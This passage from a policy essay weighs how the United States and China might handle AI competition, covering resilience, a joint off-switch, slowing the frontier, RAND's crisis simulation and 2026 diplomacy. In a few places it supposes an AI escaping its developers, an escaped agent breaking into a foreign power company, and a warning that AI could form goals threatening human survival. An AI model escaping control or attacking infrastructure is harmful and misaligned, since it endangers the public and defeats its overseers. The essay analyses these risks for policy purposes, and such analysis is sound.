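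- the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate on dangers that both fear;
- intelligence agencies would follow AI progress abroad and look for signs of misuse or loss of control;
- the United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind;
- both government and society would become much harder to damage, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice in operating when systems fail.

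Mazarr puts resilience at the centre of the strategy, and resilience depends least on a visible threshold. Suppose that reinforcing a power grid costs 5 units and cuts the damage from an AI-assisted attack from 40 units to 10. The reinforcement is worth doing if the chance of such an attack is above about 17 percent. The calculation is the same whether the attacker is a foreign army, a criminal gang or an AI that has escaped its developers, and nobody has to decide whether the AI counts as superintelligent.

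The promise not to attack is weaker, and Mazarr acknowledges that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem on their own. If China believed that the United States could soon disarm it, a promise made in calmer times would not stop it from attacking. The promise might still help in a gradual race, because each side would have less reason to treat the other's routine precautions as preparations for sabotage.

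Two parts of his plan are also in tension. He wants the United States to offer transparency, but also to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in one attack. A rival that cannot find the data centres cannot easily confirm that nothing dangerous is happening inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues would see the hardening as preparation for a monopoly, since they want data centres to remain vulnerable. Who is right depends largely on whether crossing some threshold in AI gives a decisive strategic advantage. If no such threshold exists, protecting data centres removes a temptation to attack, but if one does, protection could let the leader cross it unopposed.

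Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold would change the situation. He proposes keeping a range of ways to retaliate, so that even a state with superintelligence could not expect to attack without serious losses. Fearon's and Winter-Levy's doubts about a disarming nuclear strike support his proposal. A country whose submarines would survive such a strike can respond more calmly to its rival's progress in AI.

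### A shared project or a slower pace

States could remove the advantage of coming first by building advanced AI together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly, and compare them to the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. Members of a shared programme would all receive whatever it produced, so they could cooperate without agreeing on where the threshold was. They would still have to agree to end competing projects, which again raises the problem of inspection.

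States in a joint project would also have to decide who holds the model's weights. If every member gets a copy, any of them can leave and continue alone from the most advanced point anyone has reached. If the weights stay in one place, the state that controls that site has an advantage over the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest a joint off-switch, which would let states halt a dangerous system together. If any member could use the switch alone, no member could keep the system running against the others' wishes, but any of them could also shut it down to win an unrelated dispute.

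A less ambitious approach is to slow everyone down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his argument that AI capabilities are outpacing safeguards, and that companies, the United States and other democracies should coordinate. The Indian news agency ANI reported three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

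Embedded evaluators could be useful even if there is no threshold, and might be the first outsiders to notice one if there is. A slower pace also allows more time to fix problems, whether or not AI is about to become decisive. But a slowdown confined to democracies can last only as long as their lead. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, a four-month lead would be gone in about eight months. The lead would probably last somewhat longer than that, because some Chinese progress draws on American models and ideas and might slow as well.

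Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since his company was at or near the front when he wrote. A rival that was behind might see coordination as a way to keep it behind. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but companies further back would probably want limits that stopped the leaders first and let everyone else catch up.

### What RAND's role-players recommended

Governments have never had to choose among these options in a real AGI crisis, so RAND has simulated one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. A facilitator played the US National Security Advisor, and the participants discussed what the crisis meant, considered options from their staffs, and recommended a course of action to the president.

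In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is nearly four times what Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked the government for direct support, saying its system had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

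Participants could not observe a threshold in either turn, so they had to decide whether to believe China's schedule and the company's claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself and, in particular, to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first gives a lasting advantage. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some of the opportunities they identified involved giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

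Predd and colleagues report that participants' views on first-mover advantage shaped the rest of their advice. Those who thought AGI would bring such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, one so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

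Abraham and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, but the exercise cannot show that the beliefs caused the advice. RAND did not assign beliefs to participants at random, so someone who already wanted to confront China might have adopted the belief that justified doing so.

The scenario may also have encouraged urgency. It gave China a deadline and the American company a claim of success, which made the race appear to have a finish line from the start. Participants might have given quite different advice in a scenario about slow Chinese gains in factory automation. Six runs is also a very small sample. Even if all six groups had agreed on a recommendation, that would be only weak evidence that other groups would too. If 61 percent of all groups favoured it, six in a row would still agree about one time in 20.

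Real officials would face pressures that the players did not, including elections, company lobbyists, allies and the risk that a mistake would kill people. The exercise is better evidence about which questions advisers would ask than about what a president would do. It suggests that an adviser who persuaded the others in the room that AGI was a finish line would largely win the argument about what to do next.

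### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The US and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 setting up ways to talk about AI while continuing to compete over it. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue, according to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the first official meeting had just taken place.

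Trump did not seem to want much from AI talks with China. On 24 September, the day he met Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another round of dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead. Public test scores suggest the lead is closer to four months.

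Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the purpose of the talks on 10 November. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel would be useful in a gradual race as well as near a threshold. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as serious. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week later, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

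When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" there, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day, at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", explaining that AI, which he now calls "super intelligence", "may be too super". KJZZ notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

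Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. The details matter because one officer reviewing 600 AI-proposed targets an hour would take part in every decision but have only six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

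The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, and leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. In his CNBC interview, Bessent treated the race and the military agreement as separate matters, and insisted that the United States must stay ahead.

### Whether either government expects a threshold soon

Trump talks about AI as a race with a finish line. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a reposted Epoch Times story, reports that he told reporters "whoever wins SI wins" after announcing joint guardrails. His government's policies fit that view less consistently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China can still buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence. Trump has also extended a trade truce with China and worked on tariff cuts. A government that expected AI to decide the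 balance of power within a year or two would have little reason to let its rival buy any advanced chips.

But a government that saw AI as an ordinary technology would hardly bother to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The American position looks more like a compromise between officials who disagree. KJZZ describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales and Bessent as more hawkish. As the growing chip industry example showed, both positions can make sense, depending on how soon AI might become decisive.

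China's low orders for American chips, together with its plans for wide adoption of AI, suggest that it is preparing for a race that will last many years. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chips, an effort he thinks is many years behind. If Beijing expected a decisive threshold within two years, it should want every good chip it could get, since a factory that opened in five years would be too late. However, Bessent has an interest in presenting American controls as harmless to American sales. Chinese developers may also have been getting computing power in other ways, such as renting it abroad, and Beijing may distrust a supplier that could cut it off at any time.

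Chinese officials have nevertheless begun to write about more sudden dangers. In a September article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile use of AI could threaten China's political stability and that AI was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings, but Chen was concerned mainly with foreign enemies and political control. He did not mention the American calls for a slower pace.

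*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a stronger warning on 16 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. By contrast, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), which the journal published in May, presented AI as a driver of industrial transformation.

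The *Qiushi* article may not mark a change of policy. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and the Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article also did not call for anyone to slow down. Still, Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint depends on leaders on both sides believing that a superintelligence could escape its makers' control, and a warning in the party's journal makes it easier for Chinese officials to express that belief.

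Public conduct is only part of the evidence. The first two steps of the MAIM ladder are secret by design, so if either government were already infiltrating or sabotaging the other's AI companies, outsiders would probably not know. Preparations for a rapid takeover of private laboratories would also be secret. The joint guardrails may be more revealing if the two governments ever write them down. A rule about human approval of military strikes would fit either kind of race, but a promise to report, or not to build, AI that carries out its own research would show that both governments had a particular threshold in mind and thought it was close enough to negotiate over.
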